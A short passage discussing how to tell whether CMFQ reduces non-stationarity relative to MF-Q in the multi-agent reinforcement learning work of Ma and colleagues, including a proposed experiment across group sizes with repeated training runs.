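In the top row, MF-Q drops 20 percentage points under drift and CMFQ drops only 5. In the bottom row, both drop 20. The changing runs have the same results in both rows, 55% for CMFQ and 40% for MF-Q, and Ma and colleagues report only changing runs.

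Ma and colleagues expect non-stationarity to get worse as groups grow, so the experiment should cover several group sizes, with the number of neighbours in view rising with group size. If CMFQ reduces the problem, its advantage should grow with the number of neighbours in the changing runs and stay about the same in the steady runs. Each method would need at least five training runs per setting, because the effect is a difference between two differences, which is noisier to estimate than a single win rate.
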